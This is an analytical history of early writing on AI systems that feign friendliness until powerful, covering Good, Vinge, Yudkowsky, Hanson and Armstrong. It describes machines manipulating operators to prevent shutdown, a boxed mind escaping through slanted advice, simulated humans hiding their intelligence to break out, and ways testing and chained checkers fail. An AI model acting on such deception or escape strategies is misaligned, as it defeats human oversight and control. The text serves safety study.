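Wiener's comparison of machines with slaves is more suggestive. Slaveholders want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He imagined a clever Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman, and supposed that the slave must often have controlled his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes. Wiener did not explain how, but the slave could hardly have done this openly, so he presumably flattered his master or gave him slanted advice. Wiener used the example to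 argue that more capable machines are harder to dominate, and then returned to the problem of speed.

Wiener saw that an off switch is useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. He compared the owner of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position. A machine that feigns friendliness would put its owner in the same condition, and slowing it down might not help, because the information he received would still be misleading.

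### Good's docile machine and its operators

Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, wrote about the motives of intelligent machines several times. In 1959 he thought the important thing would be to make them aim to serve human beings. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) predicted that "properly 'motivated'" machines could make useful political and economic suggestions. He joked that people would follow the suggestions if they were sensible and came from impressive enough boxes. He also guessed, four years before Jones published *Colossus*, that the American and Russian machines would join together if they ever met at a summit.

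In the same essay, Good considered a selfish machine, which might not want to design a better machine to replace itself. His solution was to let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. This would address the machine's reluctance, but it would also give a selfish machine more power. The solution also assumes that the machine would show its reluctance, when it could agree to design a successor and do the work badly, or design one that shared its aims.

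*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, contains Good's most famous argument. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines, which could design better ones still. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Good added that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously.

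Gizmodo complains that people who quote Good's argument usually leave out the clause about docility. They also tend to omit the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. Vinge kept the clause when he quoted Good in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*.

Good's clause is about control, and he did not say that the machine might lie. But the clause relies on the machine's word where a lie would do the most harm. If the owners asked how to keep the machine under control, a docile machine would give them plausible instructions, but so would a hostile one that wanted them to adopt safeguards it could get around. The instructions are reassuring only if the owners can check for themselves that they work, and they are asking because the machine understands the problem better than they do. Good's condition is a sensible statement of what people need, but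 they can't confirm that it is met just by asking the machine.

Four years later, Good (1970) described something much closer to pretense. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, he expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and called for an association to deal with the dangers. He hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Some had suggested simply being ready to switch off the machine's power, and Good explained how the machine could prevent this in a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reproduces.

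Good's machine first recommends good pay for its operators and selects older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs, presumably so that they won't object when robots replace them. After that, no human is left to control the switch. The machine then has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks," after the English workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, and has them imprisoned or executed if necessary.

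The early steps look like ordinary staffing advice, and the owners would learn little from them about the machine's aims. Harriman learns just as little from the Georges' advice in Asimov's story, published four years later. Good's machine also stops being gentle once people can no longer switch it off, which fits the later idea of a treacherous turn quite well.

He never wrote that the machine would hide its reasons or act friendly, but readers could infer the concealment because the plan would fail if the machine announced its reasons. He concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines, "if possible, just as we should with politicians." The comparison suggests that he had insincerity in mind, since voters know that politicians may say things to win office. He gave no method for determining a machine's motivation.

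### Minsky and Drexler on delegation

Marvin Minsky, who helped found MIT's AI laboratory, wrote that it was unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. In a passage quoted in *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay on the future of computers, he left open whether people could keep "some sort of control" of the machines. He discussed the subject further in his 1984 afterword to *True Names*, Vinge's novella about hackers who meet in a shared virtual world.

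In the afterword, Minsky warned that if people tell a program what they want and let it choose the means, they may find out too late that it misunderstood them. He thought the greatest risk would come from programs designed to make themselves more powerful, because a small design error could lead them to put their own goals ahead of ours. His examples included Williamson's humanoids, Colossus and HAL.

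Minsky also mentioned the Mailman, the villain of *True Names*, whose slow typed messages help hide that it is a program. HAL and the Mailman both deceive people, but Minsky used them to show how a machine's goals could come to override ours, and he didn't discuss how anyone might detect the deception. *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists his afterword alongside "With Folded Hands" as a work on the difficulty of giving machines the right values, and that classification seems right.

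In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book mainly about machines built from individual molecules, the engineer K. Eric Drexler distinguished technical AI, which would deal with the physical world, from social AI, which would deal with human minds and might pass Turing's test. An automated engineer would need only technical AI. That could make its advice easier to trust, because a system that knew a lot about materials and very little about people would struggle to work out which lies they would believe. This protection would weaken if its owners also wanted it to explain its designs persuasively.

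Drexler also discussed how to build reliable systems from parts that sometimes fail. One technique is redundancy, in which several parts do the same job. Identical parts can share a design flaw, so engineers also use design diversity, in which separate teams build different versions. An owner could apply this to AI advice by asking several systems the same question and comparing their answers. If three systems each miss a certain danger one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand.

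That calculation is much less reassuring if the systems are lying. Three machines might give the same false answer because they all gain from it or have agreed on it. Calvin's 63 robots gave her the same explanation after spending a night together, although only one had anything to hide. Design diversity would therefore work better against honest mistakes than against feigned friendliness, unless the owner could keep the systems apart and give each a reason to expose the others.

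### Vinge's prisoner

Vinge, a novelist who also taught mathematics and computer science, opened *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) with a hidden mind that its own builders set free. He made a similar argument in his 1993 essay on the Singularity. Vinge thought it was "intrinsically impractical" to keep a superintelligent machine safe, as some people hoped to, by confining it so that it could affect the world only through what it told its keepers.

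Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their house, with only limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, given years of subjective time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" (the quotation marks are Vinge's) that would "incidentally set you free." The advice may really help the masters, but the prisoner chooses it for an effect that they don't foresee and would try to prevent.

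Vinge's prisoner conceals its aim, which comes closer to feigned friendliness than anything in Turing or Wiener. It wants something its masters oppose, understands them well enough to predict what they will do with its advice, and uses helpfulness to get out. Vinge didn't say that the prisoner would spend a long time winning its masters' trust, or describe what it would do after escaping, so his example contains only part of the later idea of a treacherous turn.

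Vinge's estimate of "years" looks too short. If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than its masters, four of its years are about two minutes for them, which is little time to persuade anyone. Five hours of the masters' time would give the prisoner about 570 years. It would spend most of those years waiting for replies, so it couldn't hold many more conversations than an ordinary person could in five hours. But it could spend years planning each sentence, while the masters had a few minutes to decide whether to act on it. They could stay safe by ignoring everything it said, but then they would have no reason to keep the machine.

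Speed doesn't explain why a machine would want to escape. Readers supply a human motive when they imagine being locked up, but a machine might have a practical reason. The car-factory AI, for example, would want to escape if it could paint more cars green outside. Yudkowsky's "That Alien Message" (2008) keeps the gap in speed, but humans are the ones who think faster.

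## The argument that a weak system's good behavior proves little

Yudkowsky (2006) argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* that an AI could seem fine while it was weak and still cause a catastrophe after it became smarter than its programmers. Developers could therefore be misled if they watched a weak AI, corrected its mistakes, and gave it more power once it behaved well. The chapter was written for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). As of January 2006, Yudkowsky knew of no major works on the subject that he could cite.

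A weak AI's good behavior could mislead its developers in two ways. The AI might be feigning friendliness, or it might behave well without any deceit and then fail when its context changes. The chapter argues in detail only for the second possibility.

### The tank story

Yudkowsky's main illustration is a story about the US Army, which wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. (A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers.) The researchers trained the network on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone until it sorted them all correctly. It then correctly sorted another 100 photographs, again half with tanks, that they had held back. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers' photographs showed tanks on cloudy days and empty forest on sunny days, so the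 network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

The researchers had been fairly careful. A network that guessed would have had about one chance in 10<sup>30</sup> of getting 100 photographs right, so the held-back set ruled out luck. It also ruled out a network that had memorized the first 100. But it couldn't distinguish a tank detector from a cloud detector, because either would have sorted every photograph correctly, giving a likelihood ratio of one. Another thousand photographs taken in the same weather wouldn't have changed that ratio, but a few photographs of tanks in sunshine would probably have exposed the mistake.

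Yudkowsky says in a note that the story may be apocryphal, because he couldn't find a first-hand report. He kept the note when part of the chapter was reprinted in 2012 as *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. The philosopher Colin Allen, whose critical reply follows the reprint, remembered hearing the story more than 25 years earlier, so it was probably circulating by 1987. Even if the story was invented, it illustrates how a system can pass a fair test on new examples and still have learned the wrong thing. Yudkowsky adds that people who build neural networks have to guard against such failures in practice.

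### The smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed in 2001 that intelligent machines should have "unconditional love for all humans" as their basic emotion. Developers would first train simple machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones, with human happiness as a reward and unhappiness as a punishment.

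Yudkowsky asked whether a network that had learned to tell smiling faces from frowning ones would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If it did, a superintelligent AI that took its values from the network might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. While the AI was weak, its only way to get smiles might be to solve the problems people gave it, as its makers intended. Once it had its own molecular factories, it could directly make things that counted as smiles and would no longer need people.

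The weak AI in this example pleases people because that is the only way it can get what it values. It isn't hiding anything, and it may never have considered what it would do with a factory. In an email about the chapter, Yudkowsky explained why more training of the same kind wouldn't help. A young AI can't produce the tiny faces, so its trainers never get to mark them as wrong. By the time it can produce them, the trainers' "frantic frowns" count for very little against an enormous number of artificial smiles.

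Many people respond that such an intelligent AI would surely know what its makers meant. The chapter answers that nobody gives the AI its own code to check for mistakes, because the code is the AI. It might understand its makers' intentions perfectly and have no reason to act on them. Programmers joke about a "Do What I Mean" instruction, but writing one would be hard, and it could also go wrong. If a programmer defined it as making the programmer as satisfied as possible with the code, a superintelligent AI might rewrite the programmer's brain.

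### Hibbard's objections

Hibbard read a draft and objected in several emails with the subject line "Two draft papers". In the first (Hibbard, 2006), he pointed out that he had never suggested using networks like the Army's. By the time anyone could build a superintelligence, he wrote, they could also build something that recognized human expressions better than people do, and tiny pictures would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he argued more sharply that Yudkowsky's scenario requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face.

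Hibbard also argued that the tank story had little to do with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and repeats those that bring rewards. He regarded reinforcement learning as a general framework that separates a system's motives from its means of achieving them. Many algorithms could fit it, including whatever the human brain uses, so a flaw in one kind of neural network wasn't evidence against the framework.

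By then Hibbard had also changed his proposal. In a 2004 paper, he described an AI with two learning processes. One would keep learning to recognize people and their happiness, with people's agreement as its reward, and the other would learn how to make them happy. In his next email, he withdrew the idea of building in fixed recognition and asked Yudkowsky to criticize a stronger design. One example was an AI that would recognize emotions as accurately as any person and combine people's happiness in a way that gave it no reason simply to increase or reduce the number of people.

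In his longest answer, Yudkowsky distinguished telling two things apart from classifying them. Any program can tell a smiley face from a human smile, because the pixels are different. His concern was whether the AI would put them in the same category. He imagined training an AI with three smiles as positive examples and dogs, cats, boats and a car as negative ones. Later it encounters smiley faces, galaxies and tiny factories. It could group the smiley faces with the smiles or with everything else, and either rule would fit its training. He thought a neural network "the size of a planet" would have made the same mistake about the tanks. He added that if the Army had wanted a weather detector and got a tank detector, people would have called that stupid too.

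Hibbard replied that people rely on broad agreement about what words refer to, and that nearly everyone agrees a molecular smiley face isn't a human being. He argued that an intelligent enough AI would learn this consensus if it were rewarded for agreeing with people.

Hibbard was right that his design differed from the tank detector, whose training ended before the Pentagon saw it. An AI that keeps learning can respond to correction when its situation changes, but this protects people only as long as they control the rewards. Yudkowsky illustrated the problem for the two-layer design with an AI that makes tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" Knowing the human consensus about agreement wouldn't by itself make an AI prefer real agreement to a recording. The chapter also tells designers not to assume they will keep control of a "reward button" that a smarter AI could take from them.

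This also poses a problem for Hibbard's side, because an AI that learns exactly what people mean by happiness can correctly answer any question about it, whether or not it wants people to be happy. As AIs get better at understanding people, such answers become weaker evidence of what the AIs are trying to do.

After the chapter, Yudkowsky quoted Hibbard's objection again in his essay *Magical Categories*. A much later essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, treats the objection as what most laypeople would think.

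### Where deceit comes in

A few passages in the 2008 chapter come close to describing feigned friendliness. In one, Yudkowsky writes that an AI whose goals work in an unforeseen way may "actively resist our attempts to correct it" and would probably win if it was smarter than a human. This is open resistance, as in the car factory. In another, he warns designers not to rely on being able to monitor an AI "against its will". That leaves open the possibility that an AI would hide things from its programmers, but he doesn't add that it would behave well in the meantime.

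The Singularity Institute stated the idea outright in 2010, just after the period when most of these early arguments appeared. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that unsafe AIs "might actively mimic safe benevolence until they became powerful", because an AI can't work toward its goals if people destroy it. They concluded that many AI designs may appear safe at first, but they gave the point only two sentences and didn't discuss what would have to be true for such mimicry to work.

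A failure caused by a change of context could also turn into feigned friendliness, as it does for the Georges in Asimov's story. An AI that has learned to value anything that looks like a smile might come to predict that its programmers would rewrite it if they caught it making tiny smiling faces. It might then wait to make them until the programmers can't interfere, and its test results would look the same as before.

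### What the argument from deceit assumes

An AI can defeat testing by feigning friendliness only if it can predict what will alarm its testers and when they are watching. Some present language models recognize when people are testing them, but in 2006 this was speculation about future systems. Yudkowsky argued that people underestimate the danger because they associate intelligence with chess and mathematics, and forget that an AI might be much better than they are at predicting and manipulating others.

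The argument also requires that acting well be easy for a weak AI. It often would be, because developers mostly ask it for useful work it has little reason to refuse. Acting well becomes harder if the developers offer the AI something it badly wants, or if they can read its internal workings, since it would then have to disguise its reasoning as well as its actions.

The AI must also gain by waiting. In a 2008 paper on basic AI drives, Steve Omohundro argued that systems with many different goals would have reasons to protect themselves and acquire resources, which suggests that they might value survival now in order to gain power later. But a weak AI may never become a strong one. If its developers plan to delete it next month and train a replacement from scratch, it gains nothing by waiting unless the replacement will share its goals. Waiting makes the most sense for an AI that expects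 to improve itself, as Yudkowsky's seed AI would.

Finally, no test can put the AI in a position of real power. Developers can tell it that it controls a power grid, or deliberately leave it a way to escape, but a capable AI may notice that the grid is fake or that someone is monitoring the escape route. Developers can only see what it does with real power by giving it that power, and by then it may be too late to act on the result.

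*Context disaster*, a later online article, compares testing to drawing samples from a barrel. The samples support conclusions about the rest of that barrel but guarantee nothing about a different one. A skeptic could raise the same doubt about any prediction, since nobody can prove by logic alone that electrons will have the same mass next year. The article responds that people need a specific reason to think the barrels differ. Such a reason exists for an AI that might be hiding its aims, because developers can punish a weak AI for misbehaving but may be unable to punish a strong one.

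### How much a passed test is worth

How much a passed test proves depends on how likely an Unfriendly AI is to pass it. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer thinks an AI is as likely to be Friendly as Unfriendly, and that a Friendly AI always passes. If an Unfriendly AI passes with probability *q*, then an AI that has passed is Friendly with probability 1/(1 + *q*). Passing raises the developer's confidence that the AI is Friendly from 50 percent to about 99 percent if *q* is 1 percent, but only to about 51 percent if *q* is 95 percent.

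Repeating the test may help. If an Unfriendly AI had an independent 5 percent chance of failing each time, about 90 passes in a row would raise the developer's confidence to 99 percent. But the failures may not be independent. If 95 percent of Unfriendly AIs understand the test well enough to pass it every time, and the other 5 percent fail the first time, the developer's confidence stays at 51 percent no matter how many times the AI passes.

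Assuming that a Friendly AI always passes also overstates the test's value. A Friendly AI might sometimes misunderstand a question, while an Unfriendly one that feared deletion would take extra care. If the Friendly AI passed 90 percent of the time and the Unfriendly one 95 percent, a pass would be slight evidence against Friendliness, lowering the developer's confidence from 50 percent to just under 49 percent. In Asimov's story "Evidence", Susan Calvin likewise cannot tell from a character's perfect conduct whether he is a robot or a good man.

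Nobody had measured *q* for any real system, so these figures can't be used to estimate how likely an AI is to be Friendly. But they show that if *q* is high, a developer's confidence has to come from something other than the test, because someone who was 90 percent sure beforehand would still be about 90 percent sure after a pass. Yudkowsky wanted the confidence to come from understanding the design. He pointed out that civil engineers can't tell whether an arbitrary structure will hold 30-ton trucks, but they can choose a bridge design that they know will hold them.

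Yudkowsky didn't have such a design for an AI. In his longest email to Hibbard, he wrote that he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, except perhaps one standard piece of mathematics. He did think some of its criticisms of other methods held up. Allen, in his reply to the reprinted chapter, compared the advice to a stockbroker's "buy low, sell high", which is hard to fault but doesn't tell anyone where to start.

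### Learning from early systems

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whom Yudkowsky thanked for comments on the chapter, was developing a general-purpose AI called Novamente. He argued during the 2000s that people couldn't determine in advance how artificial minds would develop. He thought researchers should start by building AIs of limited ability, teaching them, and studying how their goals and ethics changed before anyone built something more powerful.

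One objection to this argument is that the first AI that tries to deceive people will probably be bad at it, because lying convincingly requires a detailed understanding of what the listener knows. Even Nestor 10, the robot in Isaac Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" that is cleverer than most of the people around it, slips up over what the other robots know. Researchers can also test a program in ways they can't test a human suspect, by saving a copy and running it a thousand times while changing only whether it seems to be alone. If an early AI behaved differently when it thought it was alone, they would have a warning and an example to study.

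Goertzel's approach also reveals a gap in the smiling-faces example. A weak AI could make smiley faces with a printer, without needing a molecular factory. If it counted pictures as smiles, its developers would probably notice the printed faces and could correct it long before it controlled a galaxy. For the flaw to stay hidden, the AI would have to become powerful very suddenly, or its training would have to cover printed faces but miss some other substitute. The AI might also know not to print faces in front of people, but then it would be feigning friendliness.

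Learning from early systems has its own problems. If developers adjust an AI every time they catch it in a clumsy lie, they will eventually stop catching it, either because it has become honest or because it has become a better liar. Lessons from one system also apply to the next only if the two are alike in the ways that matter. The chapter warns that users can't see how neural networks reach their decisions, and that programs produced by simulated evolution usually do what people ask in tested situations but "may also do something else on the side." Goertzel's method therefore works better if researchers can look inside their early AIs instead of relying on their behavior.

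### Gradual change among many systems

The economist Robin Hanson, who had also commented on the chapter, doubted that any one AI would leap far ahead of the rest. He and Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008, in an exchange later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" refers to a self-improving AI suddenly becoming far more capable. Hanson thought that progress usually comes from many small innovations, which spread among competitors before anyone can use them to dominate. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse and other tools partly to get better at developing tools. The team was ahead of its time, but it didn't outpace the rest of the economy.

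If Hanson was right, an AI may not benefit from waiting to attempt a takeover. An AI with a 10 percent chance of overpowering people today might still have only a 10 percent chance in three years, because other AIs and human defenses will also have improved. With a 30 percent risk of discovery in the meantime, its overall chance falls to 7 percent. It might do better to give up on a takeover, obey the law and trade for what it wants. Its good behavior would then last as long as the balance of power did, but it would show little about the AI's aims. Hanson was fairly comfortable with this, and argued in a 2009 blog post, "Prefer Law to Values", that people should care more about whether future machines keep the law than about whether they share human values.

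Gradual change also makes tests more informative. Each new AI would be only slightly stronger than the last, so its developers would have to extrapolate only slightly from earlier tests, and an AI that misjudged its strength might rebel early and lose. But many small steps can add up to a large change, and dozens of AIs that learned from similar data could share the same hidden flaw. The AIs might also gain more by cooperating with each other than by exposing each other to people.

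Yudkowsky's chapter allowed for a world something like Hanson's. If no single AI could do catastrophic damage, it might be enough for most of them to be Friendly, because researchers would copy each other's successes. He objected to relying on this because a plan designed for slow growth could fail completely if one AI jumped ahead, whereas he thought preparing for a jump would still be useful if growth was slow. He said he couldn't support his expectation of a jump with a precise calculation.

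Yudkowsky's best analogy for a jump was the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. The reactor's behavior depended on the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. He compared a self-improving AI in which each improvement leads to an average of 0.9994 more with one in which the average is 1.0006. In the first AI, a single improvement leads to about 1,700 in total before the process dies out. In the second, the process can continue without limit, although the two averages differ by little more than a tenth of a percent.

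The pile shows why past behavior can be a poor guide, since it could not sustain a reaction at 56 layers but could at 57. It also supports Yudkowsky's view that developers need to understand what they are building. Enrico Fermi, who led the experiment, had calculated that the threshold lay between the 56th and 57th layers, rather than relying on how the pile had behaved so far. On the day of the test, he had the last control rod drawn out a little at a time and compared the readings with his predictions. Nobody working on AI in 2008 had a theory that could support a similar calculation.

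## Thought experiments and human comparisons, 2007 to 2009

Without a theory like Fermi's, some writers in the late 2000s reasoned about machines by thinking about people. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine that humanity was the machine. He also tried to explain why people who seek power with good intentions so often abuse it. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who later specialized in AI safety, proposed that AIs could check each other on people's behalf.

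### Humanity as the hidden mind

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message*, posted on May 22, 2008, is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand could be another Einstein. One night, stars across the galaxy start to brighten or dim by a factor of 256, timed so that people on Earth see one star change each second. After a month and a half, scientists have about 4.2 million bits of data. The changes then stop for ten years before a second batch arrives.

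Physicists work out that each batch is a picture of a world with five dimensions of space. They learn from the second picture that some objects are moving, and after the third they have to make a major change to their equations. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. Thousands of years later, people realize that creatures with tentacles are trying to teach them the word "rock." They conclude that humanity lives in a simulation, and that the creatures signaling to it are not very bright.

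This alarms humanity, because the same creatures can change the stars. People decide not to look for bugs in the simulation, in case they accidentally shut themselves down. Instead, psychologists guess how the creatures think and plan how to persuade them "to let us out of the box." Until then, humanity will "pretend to be stupid" so that the creatures don't notice their mistake.

It takes the creatures a million human years to explain how to reply. Most people spend that time frozen while a crew of nine cloned geniuses runs Earth. While appearing innocent, the humans learn about the creatures' psychology and persuade them to grant Internet access, which takes half an hour of the creatures' time. Five minutes later, the humans understand the network well enough to start breaking into its computers. They send hidden instructions to laboratories and pay a stranger to mix some vials that arrive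 in the mail. The mixture forms tiny machines that build better machines, and humanity can finally act in the outside world at a reasonable speed. All this takes three of the creatures' days, or half a billion human years, and the creatures never suspect anything.

Yudkowsky's stated moral was that people badly underestimate how much a mind can learn from a little data, which has little to do with deceit. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering Einstein's theory of gravity by the third frame. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a later post that reopened discussion of the essay, omits the concealment.

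Even so, the humans in the story meet all three conditions for feigned friendliness. They want to escape, which the creatures would presumably oppose; they study what the creatures believe; and they act innocent because of what they learn. They also hide how clever they are, since the creatures have little reason to take precautions against pupils they think are slow.

The humans are at the mercy of creatures that might destroy them by mistake. They want to be safe, and they don't hate the creatures. As with Vinge's prisoner, readers supply this motive from their own feelings, but a machine would need a practical one. Yudkowsky also ends his story before saying what happens to the creatures, so the story offers a motive for hiding but little indication of what a machine would do afterwards.

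### What the escape depends on

Half a billion years for the humans is three days for the creatures, so the humans think about 60 billion times faster. That speed advantage is roughly 60,000 times the one Vinge gave his confined mind. Whenever one of the creatures hesitates for a second, humanity has about 1,900 years to plan its next move.

The persuasion and the search of the network take little more than half an hour, so most of the three days presumably goes to laboratory work, mail deliveries and other things the humans can't speed up. During that time one of the creatures might notice an odd payment or wonder who ordered the vials.

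The humans also need to understand the creatures very well. They can test their theories of physics against the next picture, but a theory about how the creatures will react to a lie is much harder to test, because the creatures might switch off the simulation if the humans guess wrong.

The creatures never look inside their own computer, where a civilization is discussing how to deceive them. If they paused the simulation and learned to read one human language, they could find the plan in a library. Perhaps they can't interpret the simulation, but Yudkowsky doesn't say so.

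The story also requires humanity to keep a secret for half a billion years, with nobody warning the creatures out of sympathy or trying to make a separate deal with them. Yudkowsky partly addresses this by leaving Earth to clones who are known to work well together, supervised by "certain computer safeguards." A single AI might stick to a plan more easily, but one that ran many copies of itself could have a similar problem.

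Yudkowsky also played a confined AI in text-chat role-plays and persuaded some of the people playing his keepers to release him. He kept the transcripts secret, so others can't judge how he did it.

### The revolutionary who means what he says

In a 2007 essay on why power corrupts, Yudkowsky described someone who is dangerous even though he hides nothing. He imagined a young man in an ancestral tribe who would leave more descendants as chief, because he could take more wives and give his children more meat. The man can't ask for the job on those grounds, and other people might notice if he lied about his reasons. Natural selection could therefore favor young men who sincerely believe that the current leaders are corrupt and that the tribe needs to overthrow them. Once in power, such a man finds that he enjoys it and feels that he deserves a reward for his work, though he may still think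 he is ruling for the good of the tribe.

The young man isn't pretending, because he has no plan to abuse power, not even a subconscious one. He would pass a perfect lie detector test, as would Williamson's humanoids. But the humanoids do what they say they will, while he will break a promise he means to keep. His case is closer to a failure caused by a change of context, which here is his gaining power.

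Catching liars therefore solves only part of the problem. Suppose a developer screens 1,000 AIs, of which 800 would use power well, 100 plan to abuse it, and 100 have no such plan but would abuse it once they had it. A lie detector that catches 90 percent of those planning abuse leaves 910 AIs, of which 110, or about 12 percent, would abuse power. A perfect lie detector would reduce that share only to about 11 percent.

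Yudkowsky's explanation was about people and doesn't transfer directly to machines, which have no ancestors who gained wives by becoming chief. A similar selection process could still affect them. If a developer deletes every AI that shows an interest in power and copies the others, some of the survivors may be harmless, some may be hiding their interest, and others may not develop one until they have power. One reader of the essay added that the ability to get things done is useful for almost any goal, so only a desire for power over others needs an evolutionary explanation.

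There is fairly little evidence for Yudkowsky's account. He acknowledged that readers might call it a just-so story, and that it would need reworking to fit hunter-gatherer bands, which tend to be egalitarian. A reader suggested that tyrants such as Stalin may not have betrayed their ideals, because those ideals may have permitted mass imprisonment from the start.

Yudkowsky's most direct evidence was a personal experience. A reporter had written an unfair article about him, and he was writing his own account of how it felt when he thought that he could make the reporter look bad and nobody would challenge him. The thought alone gave him a rush of pleasure that took a few minutes to fade. If other people react like this, imagining power may be enough to produce some of its effects, and a sincere person could learn from a simulated test how power might affect him. The test would be less useful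 against someone already pretending, who would try to hide his reaction.

Yudkowsky thought people could resist the temptation of power, and gave George Washington's refusal of a crown as an example. But he said a few stories about someone refusing power weren't a good reason to trust that person as a tyrant. He would praise someone who wrote a working constitution more highly than the wisest king. Limits on power can restrain a ruler whether he is lying or wrong about himself, as long as somebody is strong enough to enforce them.

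### Armstrong's chain of AIs

People might be unable to enforce any limits on an AI much more intelligent than they are. Armstrong suggested a way around this in a 2007 manuscript. He summarized it in *Chaining God* (Armstrong, 2008) for SL4, a mailing list about advanced technology that Yudkowsky had founded. In the abstract for a talk, he wrote that his approach would reduce the problem of friendliness to "the somewhat easier problem of trust."

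Under a proposal called AGI chaining, people would first build an AI simple enough for them to understand and check. That AI would check a slightly more capable one, which would check the next, and so on up to a "GodAI" far beyond human understanding. In the wiki entry *AGI Chaining*, TerminalAwareness, Kaj_Sotala and Alex_Altair explain that each AI could be only as advanced as its creator was able to understand. Progress would be slow, but no checker would have to judge an AI far more capable than itself.

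The GodAI would predict the results of living under a particular moral system, but people would still decide whether those results were morally acceptable. Armstrong thought people were clueless about predicting such consequences but good at judging them. He doubted that a single wish would be enough to make an AI friendly. He also doubted "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

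TerminalAwareness and colleagues list what people should do when something goes wrong. If an AI admits that it is untrustworthy, or another AI reports it, people should collect diagnostic information and start over. They should also start over if the AIs pass their checks and then misbehave. If the AIs can prevent people from shutting them down, people can only negotiate and hope, and if the chain "breaks invisibly," people are probably doomed.

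The chain could break if the fourth AI had a hidden aim that the third AI missed. The fourth could then approve a fifth that shared its aim, and every AI above the fifth would depend on a dishonest judge. The first three would still be honest, so people would get sincere assurances from the AIs they understood best. Their skill at judging moral systems wouldn't help if the fourth AI passed down false predictions.

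A long chain also gives errors more chances to occur. If each check independently has a 99 percent chance of being right, all 20 checks in a chain will be right about 82 percent of the time. Smaller steps could make each check easier, but halving their size doubles the number of checks, so it helps only if it cuts the chance of an error at each check by more than half.

Restarting after failures causes another problem. Suppose 20 percent of chains are sound, 75 percent fail in a way people notice, and 5 percent fail unnoticed. If people restart after every failure they notice, the chain they keep has a one in five chance of being broken. The diagnostic information might improve the odds if it helps people fix the causes of failure.

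TerminalAwareness and colleagues also consider an AI that claims the chain is slowing it down too much to make further progress. People might then accept the limit, or decide to use an AI they couldn't fully trust. Both an honest AI and one that wanted to escape supervision could have good reason to make this claim.

The chain has an advantage over testing a finished AI from the outside, because each checker understands the design of the AI it is checking. This matters most for an AI like the young revolutionary, which could honestly say that it had no wish to abuse power, so its checker would have to find the flaw in the design. Armstrong called the procedure robust and said it would not fail catastrophically if the top AI had limited intelligence, but that does not address the case of an intelligent and dishonest AI. He asked the list for more ways the paper could be wrong.

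### Mailing lists and the 2009 papers

Much of the early discussion took place on mailing lists, so it is hard to establish who first wrote that an AI might act friendly until it was strong. *AI Risk & Opportunity* says that many ideas Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel later developed in public were discussed on the Extropians list, which started in 1991. The list's subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private. Muehlhauser wrote that the agreement covered everything before 1998, but a reader who copied the archive found posts from 1996 and 1997. Muehlhauser replied that he had probably got the year wrong.

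Some later discussions on the lists came close to the subject. In June 2006, Hibbard sent part of his argument with Yudkowsky to four lists, including SL4 and the Extropians' chat list, but the two were arguing about whether an AI would learn the wrong goal. Armstrong's post of March 2008 is about trust but doesn't describe an AI that behaves well to win it. The plan to "pretend to be stupid", which appeared two months later, is more explicit, but it is about hiding intelligence. The Singularity Institute's statement that unsafe AIs might mimic benevolence until they became powerful dates from 2010. Someone may well have made the point earlier on one of the lists, since Good had come close to it in 1970.

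In *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) questioned two assumptions that machine ethics researchers often made, that machines would be less capable than people and that a human society would develop them gradually and keep them within it. They argued that these assumptions made it much easier to design a desirable machine, but might not hold once machines reached the human level. The assumptions also make a machine's past behavior more informative, as Hanson's gradual progress would.

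The same three researchers compared machines with people more directly in *Which consequentialism?* (2009), which considered the special problems of a human-level machine that follows a consequentialist theory and set it beside people who hold the same explicit principles. Consequentialism is the view that an action's results determine whether it is right, though its supporters disagree about many details, including what makes a result good. A person who says that only results matter usually also has ordinary scruples, and his friends don't expect him to kill one stranger to save two others. A machine could sincerely state the same principle without those scruples, so people who judged it by their experience of human consequentialists might trust it too much.

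## Robots that evolved deceptive signals

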